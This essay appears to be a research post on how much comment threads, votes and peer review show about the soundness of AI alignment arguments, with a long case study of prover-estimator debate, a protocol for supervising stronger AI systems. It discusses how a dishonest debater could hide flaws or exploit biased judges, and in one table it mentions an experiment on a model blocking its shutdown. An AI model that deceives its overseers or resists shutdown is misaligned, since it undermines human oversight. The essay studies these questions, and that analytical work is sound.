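The 30% is an assumption, and commenters sometimes object to sound posts. If they wrongly object to 14 of the 70 sound posts, the figure in the 60% row rises from 15% to 18%, because fewer sound posts remain among the clean threads.

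An error appears in a thread only if someone who knows enough studies the relevant step, notices the problem and writes about it. If the chances of these are 50%, 50% and 40%, readers notice 25% of errors but only 10% appear in the thread. When Evan Hubinger saw the flaw in the argument about "emergent" learning algorithms, he told a colleague and left no comment, so the thread looked the same as if he had missed it.

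### How often anyone comments

*Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, Costa and colleagues, 2023) covers all 52,736 biology and medicine papers that scientists posted in 2020 on two preprint servers, which host papers made public without waiting for a journal's review. After seven and a half months on average, 7.3% of the papers had received a comment.

The team then read 1,125 comments by non-authors about the papers' content. About 62% included a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 98 (8.7%) openly questioned a conclusion. Even if each of those 98 concerned a different paper, fewer than one preprint in 100 had a comment questioning its conclusions. Fewer than 2% of the comments contained new data or a new analysis, so nearly all the critics had only read the paper.

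Those figures do not show how many of the uncommented papers were flawed. *Post-publication peer review and the identification of methodological and reporting issues* (Davidson, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a detection rate by examining 500 randomised trials of drug treatments for COVID-19. Pairs of trained reviewers had already assessed the trials with a standard tool for a large evidence survey. They found problems in 89% of the trials, including 391 (78%) with problems that the authors could easily have fixed, such as a missing description of how patients were assigned to treatments. Davidson and colleagues then collected every comment on the trials from preprint servers and PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. Only 74 trials had any comments, and in 46 the comments raised something easy to fix.

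If the 46 trials in which commenters raised a fixable problem were all among the 391 that had one, commenters raised a fixable problem in 12% of those 391. At that rate, silence would lower a 30% chance of error only to about 27%. The rate is low mainly because 85% of the trials had no comments. Commenters raised a fixable problem in 62% of the 74 trials that did have comments.

The 62% figure is not a reliable detection rate for a post with an active thread. People who have found a fault have more reason to comment than people who haven't, so the trials with comments were probably not typical. Commenters who raised one problem may also have missed others, and Davidson and colleagues did not check whether the comments were right.

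The results also differ by type of problem. The trained reviewers found incomplete reporting in 49% of the trials, and comments mentioned it in 6%. For selective reporting, where the published results don't match the planned ones, the figures were 52% and 1%. A reader can notice a missing detail in the paper, but has to compare the paper with the trial's registered plan to find selective reporting. Commenters also pointed out plain errors in 5% of the trials and problems with the statistical analysis in 3%, neither of which was on the reviewers' list of fixable problems.

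#### Timing and private feedback

In Davidson and colleagues' sample, half the comments came more than 10 days after the preprint, or more than 29 days after the journal article. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* found that, among preprints with exactly one comment, praise arrived after a median of 13 days, criticism after 21 and full review reports after 46. A thread that is only a few days old is therefore likely to look more favourable than it will later. If the initial chance of an error is 30%, and commenters would eventually catch 60% of errors but make only half of those catches in the first ten days, a thread with no reported errors on day ten leaves the chance of error at 23% instead of 15%.

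Readers comment more on the Alignment Forum, where posts averaged four or five comments by 2021, though many may have had none. But attention there goes mainly to new posts, so if nobody has pointed out an error within a few weeks, further silence may add little evidence that a post is correct. The flaw in the resampling proof came to light after two months, when casual readers had long moved on, because two people had decided to study the proof.

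Some criticism never appears in a thread. In *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors*, a survey of researchers, more than half of the respondents had received feedback on a preprint, but only 41.6% of the feedback was public. Silence may therefore mean that nobody has read a post closely, or that several people have and the author has already fixed the problems they found. An acknowledgement listing who read a draft and which parts they checked helps a reader tell which happened.

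### What referees find when they agree to look

Commenters read whatever interests them, whereas a journal's referees agree to assess the whole paper. Researchers have tested how thorough referees are by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the referees catch.

In a 1998 trial, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses into it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number. Smith, the journal's editor, reported in a 1997 editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none.

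In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, has since reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

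These counts may understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ*'s unwitting subjects recalled telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listing three and offering to look for more. Smith accepted that peer review is difficult to study but maintained that most reviewers miss most errors. The letter is a reason to doubt the exact rate of about a quarter, but it doesn't explain why 16% of reviewers reported no errors.

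A thread's advantage over a single referee is its number of readers. If each reader had a one in four chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, five readers would together find 76% of the errors. But some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose instead that each reader has an even chance of noticing each error in the easier half and no chance of noticing the rest. Each reader still finds a quarter of the errors on average, but five readers together find only 48%, and adding more readers can't raise the total above 50%.

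Schroter and colleagues' results are closer to the second case. Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers, but they were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. If a thousand readers all know the same things, they may catch few errors that the first ten missed.

Smith wrote in his editorial that nobody had compared peer review with letting editors publish what they liked and having readers sort the good from the bad on the letters pages. The second approach is close to how LessWrong works. The closest experiment he could cite was at the *Medical Journal of Australia*, which put accepted papers online with the reviewers' comments and invited readers to comment before the final version appeared. Everyone involved liked it, but the authors made few changes to their papers.

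### Votes and agreement

A vote is evidence that an argument is correct only if people are more likely to vote for sound arguments than for flawed ones. On LessWrong, a reader can upvote a post in good faith without checking any step of its argument. The post on "emergent" learning algorithms had 58 karma before Rohin Shah objected to it.

Karma is still indirectly useful because a post with many votes has had many readers. A thread in which no one points out an error should therefore be more reassuring under a popular post than under an obscure one, at least about the kinds of error the post's readers can find.

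Comments that express agreement are stronger evidence when the commenters checked the argument independently. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that anyone who checks an argument endorses it 95% of the time if it is sound and 50% of the time if it is flawed. If the argument starts with a 30% chance of being flawed, one endorsement lowers that to about 18%, and endorsements from three people who checked independently lower it to about 6%. But if two of the three relied on the third person's judgement, the chance is still about 18%. Readers can rarely tell which happened unless the commenters say what they did.

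"I reran the notebook and got the same numbers" is stronger evidence than "great post" because it describes a check that could have failed. It also lets readers see which errors are still possible, since rerunning code can't reveal that the code measures the wrong thing. None of the people who congratulated John Wentworth and David Lorell on their proof about natural latents described checking the resampling step that the proof relied on.

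A community's agreement on an idea is weakest as evidence when its members learned the idea from the same few texts, as happened with the coherence theorems.

### Whether reviewers would read the details

In the winter of 2022–23, LessWrong's team encouraged alignment researchers to use its yearly Review of posts from 2021, because many in the field had said they wanted more review. The team named Shah and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, among the people it had talked with about this. Shah replied that he had often complained about confused alignment work but wasn't optimistic that reviews would fix it. He said reviewers would have to reason better than the authors, and he expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. Shlegeris agreed.

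Another participant distinguished between judging how important a work is and examining its details, and thought that forum discussions contained a lot of judgement about importance but little examination of details. Shah had a similar impression, and added that typical commenters didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. If they are right, forty comments about whether a research programme is promising are almost no evidence about whether the steps of its argument follow from one another.

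Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong team member who posts as Raemon, thought this pessimism was partly self-defeating. He argued that Shah and Shlegeris presumably reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so they could write the reviews they thought were missing. He also suggested that reviews of details were more useful soon after publication, while judgements of importance were better made two years later. If so, the yearly Review would be the wrong time to look for errors.

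Shah replied that he had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months. He said the work he was more optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and he gave their authors feedback privately. Public feedback would take perhaps ten times as much work, since he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. A thread can therefore lack any mention of a problem that a specialist has already described to the author.

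Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, objected to the claim that reviewers must be better than authors, arguing that they need only make different mistakes. Suppose an author misses 20% of the errors in a draft and a reviewer would miss 40%. If their mistakes are independent, 8% of the errors get past both. If the reviewer misses everything the author missed, all 20% remain. Shah conceded that he had overstated his case but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems.

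The flaw in the resampling proof suggests that both were partly right. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood could have found it without being better mathematicians than the proof's authors, but they also spent far more time on the proof than most commenters would.

Sebastian Farquhar's answer to that difficulty was to pay for reviews. Some people had told him that alignment researchers already get enough feedback from colleagues and the Forum. He doubted it, because criticism from people who think differently is unpleasant to receive and laborious to give, so authors ask for too little of it and reviewers offer too little. He proposed a venue that would pay a pool of relevant experts for careful work, reject unsuitable papers within a week and review the rest within two. He also wanted to use prediction markets on each paper's eventual impact to give more weight to reviewers who forecast well.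 Paid reviewers would still miss some errors, as the *BMJ* trials suggest, but readers would at least know that somebody qualified had read the whole argument, which they can't infer from a thread with no criticism in it.

#### The 2021 trial

Two years earlier, Collman had taken part in a project to get "a better idea of what a peer-review for AI Alignment would look ...", as Shimi, Collman and Perret put it in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*. One of the results, *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, lists their questions: how much easy but useful feedback people would produce if they treated reviewing as part of their job, whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, and what sort of review would help the field.

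The post under review, by Daniel Kokotajlo, considers what people could do with a trillion times more computing power ("+12 OOMs", or orders of magnitude). The reviewers wrote that its relevance relied mostly on the hypothesis that this much computing power could plausibly become available soon. Kokotajlo replied that his post did not assume this and that he didn't believe it. He was working within an existing framework that separates the question of how much computing power would be enough with the knowledge of 2020 from the question of how quickly the amount available will grow. An organiser of the yearly Review later agreed that the reviewers had not described the post fairly.

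Three people who set out to review the post carefully still objected to something the author had not claimed. The public thread was useful here because readers of the review could also find the author's reply, whereas a journal referee might have made the same mistake in private. The episode also suggests that not every alignment researcher can review every other's work, since the reviewers' mistake concerned the framework that the post took for granted.

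Readers of the trial also disagreed about whether reviews should be public. One worried that public reviews would discourage authors who feared for their reputation. This reader wanted the reviewers to ask permission first. The reviewers replied that work posted on an open forum should be subject to public review, but agreed that they should warn authors. They had in effect sought consent for the first two reviews by asking people what they wanted reviewed. The same concern about reputations probably keeps some objections out of ordinary threads.

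The trial could not establish what share of the errors the reviewers found, because nobody knew how many errors the chosen posts contained.

### Whether the pattern by type of error is real

In the best-documented corrections, commenters seem to find ambiguous words and misused probabilities quickly, while undefined terms and assumptions about behaviour go uncorrected for years. Part of this pattern may come from how people classify errors, since several well-known errors fit two types. In several cases, somebody had also stated the problem long before the work that made it famous.

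| Error | One classification | Another classification | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited coherence theorems omit Completeness | Unstated definition | Hidden assumption about preferences | Comments and posts in 2018 and 2019 made parts of the point |
| Debaters cannot always expose a false argument | Hidden empirical assumption | A theorem stretched to cover players with limited computing power | The inventors of debate stated the doubt in 2018 |
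| A consistent probe need not track the truth | Hidden empirical assumption | A gap that a reader can see in the formula | The method's inventor discussed a form of it in a post |
| Blocking a shutdown shows a wish to survive | Hidden empirical assumption | Ambiguous instructions | Palisade added an instruction to allow shutdown |

In all these cases, someone had raised some version of the doubt before the decisive work. Hidden empirical assumptions appear to last much less time if one measures how long it took someone to raise the error rather than how long it took someone to settle it.

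The labels can also make the pattern circular, because people tend to call an error a hidden empirical assumption when an experiment exposed it, and then observe that hidden empirical assumptions survive until someone runs an experiment. If a commenter had posted the two-minute check of the probe's formula on the day the method appeared, the same mistake might now be an example of an error that threads catch.

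There are also very few cases. Suppose comments caught three of four errors visible in the text and one of four that depend on behaviour. If comments were equally likely to catch either type, a split at least this favourable to the hypothesis would still appear in about a quarter of such collections.

Famous errors are unusual. The two that Shah and Elliott Thornley responded to were both prominent, one in a highly voted post and the other in a claim that people had repeated for 15 years. Nobody has a comparable record of mistakes in posts with few votes.

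Patel and Chan (2026), in *You can just review things*, describe cases of online criticism with very different outcomes. In one, scientists on social media mocked a journal's AI-generated diagram of a rat with enormous genitals. The journal issued an expression of concern the same day and soon retracted the paper. In another, an economist complained on Twitter that a paper on slavery and Jim Crow had overlooked relevant earlier findings. The published article remains uncorrected, and Patel and Chan saw no sign that its authors knew of the complaint. They chose cases for what each could add to a theory, so the collection can show what happens but not how often.

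Undetected errors are the hardest to take into account, and a study of clinical trials gives some idea of how many there can be. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* paired 50 randomly chosen retracted reports with the preceding unretracted trial in the same journal. Three scientists read all 100 with the retraction marks removed. According to *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a later paper that summarises the result, 84% of the retracted trials had mathematical or factual discrepancies, but so did 48% of the others. A list of retractions would have missed 24 of the 66 reports with discrepancies.

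Some of the pattern is probably real despite these problems. Commenters on medical trials also mentioned missing details much more often than selective reporting, and the *BMJ*'s referees caught some kinds of error better than others. These results come from other fields and use other categories of error, but the people who classified the errors did not choose famous cases. The results support the broad idea that readers rarely catch errors they could find only by looking something up elsewhere, but provide little evidence about the six types of error in alignment arguments.

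### What a fair sample would look like

A fair test would draw posts at random from a list of every post in a given year that argues for a claim about alignment, with as many from the bottom of the karma range as from the top. Two auditors would read each post separately, without its comments, votes or author's name, and record every serious error they found. Before anyone opened the thread, they would assign each error a type and note what they had to do to find it. Someone would then check whether a commenter had raised the error, how long it took and whether the author accepted it. Authors should also get a chance to answer the auditors, who will sometimes be wrong.

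Comparing two auditors' lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second auditor found half of the errors the first one found, so if they work independently, the 10 are probably about half of the total. The total is then about 20, and since the auditors found 16 between them, about four remain. If they tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

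Auditors would need a large sample to estimate how often commenters catch each type of error. If commenters caught five of ten errors of one type, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. If they caught 20 of 40, the range would be 34% to 66%. Collecting 40 errors of each of the six types would take about 800 posts, assuming that 30% of posts contain one error and the types are equally common. Reading each post twice, at three hours per reading, would take 4,800 hours, and three hours would not have been enough for the resampling proof.

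Planting errors would take less work, because the researchers would already know how many there were. But posting a deliberately false argument on a public forum would mislead people who read it before the experiment ended. Volunteers could review doctored drafts privately instead. They might read more suspiciously than usual, although in Godlee's trial the reviewers who knew they were in a study did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

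Even good auditors would miss assumptions that only an experiment can test. Choosing older posts would help, because auditors could use later experiments, but the resulting rates would describe the commenters of 2018 or 2019 rather than today's.

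## Matching each claim in a post to a check

A reader deciding whether to rely on a post can split it into separate claims and ask which check could have exposed a mistake in each one, without waiting for a study of 800 other posts.

1. Write each claim as a single sentence, including any that the argument needs and the author leaves out.
2. Decide what would show that the claim is false, such as a second meaning, a counterexample or an observation.
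3. Find out whether anybody has looked for that, and how.
4. Note which other claims fail if this one does.

The third step matters most, because a thread can be long and well informed even if nobody in it has done the check a particular claim needs.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing a new form of AI debate, is a good test of this procedure because it combines a theorem, a new definition, a claim about real arguments and a claim about training. It summarises a paper the two wrote with Georgios Piliouras. Irving's LessWrong page lists the post with 89 karma and 19 comments, some of them by specialists.

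### How the protocol works

The new rules are a response to obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. Bob now only has to say how doubtful each part of Alice's argument is, instead of choosing which part to attack.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He can make it depend on the answers to earlier ones.
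3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until a human judge can settle the question directly.

Alice gains when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses when it is wrong in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of his error, and the stakes rise each round.

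Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw.

The theorem establishes *soundness*, which means that a lying Alice cannot profit on average against a suitable Bob, and *completeness*, which means that an honest Alice can guarantee herself some reward whatever Bob does. Completeness requires her argument to be stable, roughly meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates for the subclaims cannot produce a large error about the main claim.

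| Claim | What could show that it is false | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | A gap in the proof, or a counterexample | Three researchers found the first version wrong and repaired it |
| The definition of "stable" fits the proof | A small case worked out by hand | The same correction replaced the definition |
| Alice and Bob know the same things | A flaw that only Alice can find | A commenter asked about it and Irving confirmed the assumption |
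| The human judge has no consistent bias | Judges who misjudge some kinds of claim | A commenter raised it and Irving agreed that it was a serious issue |
| True answers usually have stable arguments | Failed attempts to construct them | Commenters proposed experiments |
| Training models this way makes them honest | A training run | One attempt, with small models that learned little |

### A theorem that changed after publication

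Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, was impressed by the technical work, and no one in the Alignment Forum thread questioned a step of the proof. But according to a footnote in the July 2026 version of the paper, the earlier main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers outside the original team found and fixed the problem. The error had been public for up to 13 months.

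The old definition considered a Bob whose probability for each subclaim was off by less than a small amount ε, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. It required his probability for the main claim to be off by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the main claim. This left out a Bob whose errors occur together, although the rules let him link his estimates in any way he likes.

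Suppose nine subclaims are all true, and the main claim holds if at least five of them are. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. If he treats these chances as independent, he need only give the main claim a 0.09% chance of being false. But he could instead assign an 18% chance to five of the nine, chosen at random, being false together. He would still give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, but would now give the main claim an 18% chance.

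The new definition covers every such combination. In it, ρ is the largest factor by which errors can grow from one level to the next, 1.8 in this example. If the main claim needs all nine subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false with probability 90%, so ρ is 9. In the repaired theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, where the largest reward in the last round is 1.

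| How nine subclaims support the main claim | ρ | Guaranteed reward after three rounds of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| At least five must be true | 1.8 | About 1/10 |
| All nine must be true | 9 | 1/6,561 |

Barnes had come close to this in the thread. She remarked that the definition seemed very strong because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was asking whether the condition was too strict to be useful, not whether the theorem followed from it. The new definition allows such arguments, but they earn so little reward that it would have almost no effect on training.

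The paper's acknowledgements thank eight people, including Barnes for "good probing on the stability requirement". They also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. The authors do not say when each reader helped or how much of the proof anyone formalized in Lean. Because the theorem is false, a complete formal proof would have failed.

### What the commenters found

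The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two debaters have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. Gurkenglas expected there was a reason for assuming this but could not find it stated anywhere. Irving was surprised that the word "heuristic" was missing from the final text, and suggested that the authors had left the assumption out because they had taken it for granted for years. He said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

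A whole research group shared this assumption, but nobody had written it down plainly until a reader exposed it within a couple of months by asking a one-line question. The formal work already existed, as a set of functions that both debaters could call, but the reader needed a sentence explaining it. This differs from the initial expectation that such gaps survive until someone does formal work.

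Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if judges have a consistent bias, for example if they always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could lead the debate to one where Bob must either contradict the judge or contradict himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias could break the method and called it a big issue that he hoped to get more people working on.

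Barnes also thought the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The July 2026 version still has the same title.

### What Barnes and Pfau disagreed about

Barnes wrote that the result should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the AI Security Institute's safety case for debate, asked why. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would see the theorem as significant news, unless they already understood that the problem threatened only completeness.

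Barnes said she had always seen it that way. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without rejecting honest arguments that are long and delicate. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what "solving obfuscated arguments" means. It could mean that liars stop winning, which the theorem addresses, or that honest debaters with delicate arguments start winning, which it doesn't address. Substituting each meaning for the phrase shows that Barnes and Pfau could agree on the mathematics, but it leaves open how often a true answer has a stable argument, and some clearly don't have one. One commenter gave the example of whether the largest person in the world is male. The answer is almost certainly yes if men are slightly larger than women on average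 and almost certainly no if women are slightly larger, so a tiny error about the average reverses it.

Barnes noted that stable arguments might be more common than they appeared in her experiments, because the honest debaters in her physics debates may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. One way to test this would be to repeat the debates with honest debaters who have practised using such evidence, and count how many questions they win. If they won nearly all of them, obfuscation would rarely be a problem, but if they won only half, the protocol would be rejecting half of the true answers in order to keep out false ones.

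Barnes also wanted well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and a high standard of success. Many studies test only whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. With 1,000 quick questions for each method, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would pass that test, though the judge would still be wrong a quarter of the time. If a judge made no mistakes in 59 careful debates, that would be good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the judge is right more than 95% of the time. Irving agreed, and said that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

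Pfau proposed a different experiment, in which two debaters see a textbook's proof and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, while the judge cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater can describe another correct proof that the book does not use. The honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there. The experiment would test the protocol on the kind of judgement research advice requires.

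Pfau also expected that, even without debate, language models would apply much of what they learn on checkable questions to vaguer ones. If so, the value of debate depends on how much reliability it adds for the effort it takes, which a count of stable arguments would not measure.

### Independent evidence and its limits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer one general way to make an argument stable. Alice supports each basic claim with several pieces of evidence, and a majority vote settles the claim. If nine pieces are each independently wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million cases.

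The forum post describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The paper adds a qualification that the post's summary omits. If debaters use majority voting to get stability, safety depends on the evidence being independent, and the protocol does not check this.

A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when the pieces of evidence are not independent. If all nine pieces rely on one source, they fail together 1% of the time, even though each still looks 99% reliable on its own. Adding more pieces from the same source doesn't help. The writer, who is 14, asked for scrutiny because no specialist had checked the work, and credited the original paper with naming the problem.

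The calculation is correct, but one summary in it is too reassuring. The writer explains that if errors have a correlation of only 0.01, any amount of evidence is equivalent to at most 100 independent pieces. That is true of the variance, but 100 independent pieces that are each wrong 1% of the time would practically never produce a wrong majority, while the writer's own worst-case bound allows one in about 1 of every 2,400 cases. Anyone can check this on paper. Whether real evidence in a debate is correlated at 0.01 or at 0.5 depends on the sources, and finding out would require a study of past debates.

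### Whether training follows the theorem

The soundness proof shows that a good Bob exists by constructing him, repeatedly correcting his estimates against the right answers. According to the paper, nobody could do this in practice, because the debate is meant to find the right answers. The proof's upper limit on Bob's computation also grows steeply with the number of subclaims per round, and with ten subclaims it includes a factor of about 10 billion. A trained Bob might need far less, but the theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find him.

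In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both were copies of a language model with one billion parameters, and later three and eight billion. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch to increase its reward.

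Neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered near 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou do not regard their result as a refutation of the protocol, and they did not measure obfuscation. But they conclude more than their data support. They report in the abstract that the agents settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or carry no information. However, the prover's behaviour barely changed from that of the untrained model, which suggests that it had hardly learned anything. They also call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, yet list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations.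 The experiment shows that this training recipe did not get learning started in small models. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory, which helps explain why there have been few other attempts.

Even a successful run would leave a further claim to check. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an argument that if debate makes models truthful, people can ask them what to do, so solving debate solves alignment. The speaker rejects it because its defenders retreat to a narrower claim when challenged. A reader can check the step from truthfulness to alignment by listing what else would have to be true, including that the model acts on the answers it gives.

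### What each check costs and what it can find

The protocol's history involved most of the available checks, and the earlier cases give some idea of their price.

| Check | Cost and speed | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Minutes to hours for each reader, mostly in the first weeks | Second meanings, missing premises, misleading titles | Steps that need recalculating, and facts about behaviour |
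| Private feedback on a draft | Less work than a public review, and done before publication | The same, plus slips that specialists recognise | Whatever the author's colleagues also take for granted |
| Recalculation or replication | About 20 hours, then several days, for the resampling proof; days of computing for a small training run | False theorems, coding mistakes, results that depend on the prompt | A sound result that answers the wrong question |
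| Machine-checked proof | About a month for Lorell's theorem, with help from language models | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the intended one, and false premises about the world |
| Paid or journal review | Two weeks in Farquhar's proposal | Problems in parts that no volunteer would read | Most planted errors, in the *BMJ* trials |
| AI reviewers | Often minutes | Slips, overlooked replies, some counterexamples | Uncertain for alignment arguments |

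The easiest suitable check depends on the claim. Ten more comments on the theorem would probably have added little, since specialists had already discussed the definition without testing it. Working through a case with nine subclaims takes about an hour and shows that linked errors matter. The claim that real arguments are stable needs a number that neither comments nor Lean can supply.

A journal would be most useful if it assigned these jobs separately. One referee could work through small cases of a theorem, and another could list the claims about people and models that the argument needs. If the journal then published what each referee had checked, readers would learn much more than they do from publication alone, which is a weak signal. Guan and Hou's paper, for example, appeared in the proceedings of a symposium series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence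 despite its mismatch.

#### AI reviewers

Language models can check every sentence of a post for less than it costs to recruit one expert, but the work of checking false alarms can use up the saving. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, one of them wrong, and an AI reviewer flags the wrong step 60% of the time and each sound step 5% of the time. It would raise about three flags per post on average, and only about one in five would be right. A reviewer that caught fewer errors but flagged only 1% of sound steps could be more useful, because people would keep reading its reports.

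Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, aim for this kind of precision in competition mathematics. To find solutions that read fluently but are subtly wrong, five different AI agents analyse a proposed answer independently and then exchange their analyses. Researchers can compare the agents' verdicts with known answers, but alignment posts have no answer key, so a success rate from mathematics does not directly apply to them, least of all to a step that depends on how people behave.

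The problem is smaller when the AI returns something that a person or a program can verify. Readers did not have to trust Claude's counterexample about natural latents, for example, because they could compute the errors themselves. A program can also check Lean proofs, and machines are getting better at writing them. Axiom Prover, the leading system on Lean's leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, has solved 264. If authors can get a formal proof in days, it becomes reasonable to ask for one whenever a safety argument depends on a theorem.

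### Claims that cannot be tested yet

One objection to this procedure is that it favours claims about present systems. Debate is supposed to help people supervise AI systems that know far more than they do, and we may learn almost nothing about such systems from an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model. Waiting for the right systems also means testing the safety method only once the danger has arrived. Irving told 80,000 Hours that full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. On that schedule, a three-year research programme might finish too late to affect anything.

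Ignoring a correct argument also has a downside, so the evidence required for a claim should depend on how someone would use it. If a company adds prover-estimator debate to its existing safeguards and the theory is wrong, it wastes some computing power. If it relies on the theory to stop having engineers review AI-written code, the same error removes a protection. A plausible argument may justify the first decision, but the second needs evidence that the method works on that company's models.

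The other reply is that people can often test parts of an argument long before the system it concerns exists. Several of the protocol's assumptions would allow this now:

- *Judges' bias.* Ask people to judge the same claims in cheerful and gloomy wording, and see whether their answers change.
- *Hidden flaws.* Let two models debate whether a number has factors, when only the experimenters know them, and see whether the estimator learns to spread its doubt across the ranges instead of guessing.
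- *Equal knowledge.* Pair a weaker estimator with a stronger prover, and find how large the gap must be before the prover can hide a flaw.

Guan and Hou recommend a similar order of work. They would first check that the judge model gives consistent verdicts, then check that subclaims bear on the claims above them, and then train the estimator alone. They would train both debaters together and test obfuscation only after these steps.

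Such tests are more informative when they fail. If estimators cannot learn to spread their uncertainty over ten ranges, the protocol's supporters must explain the failure, perhaps by showing that larger models do better. If they can, the result applies only to numbers and models like those in the test, and does not show that Bob could keep up with a much stronger Alice. Irving replied to Gurkenglas that the method needs some way to make sure that Bob knows what Alice knows. Until someone supplies one for systems where Alice is much stronger, this remains an assumption, however many small tests succeed.
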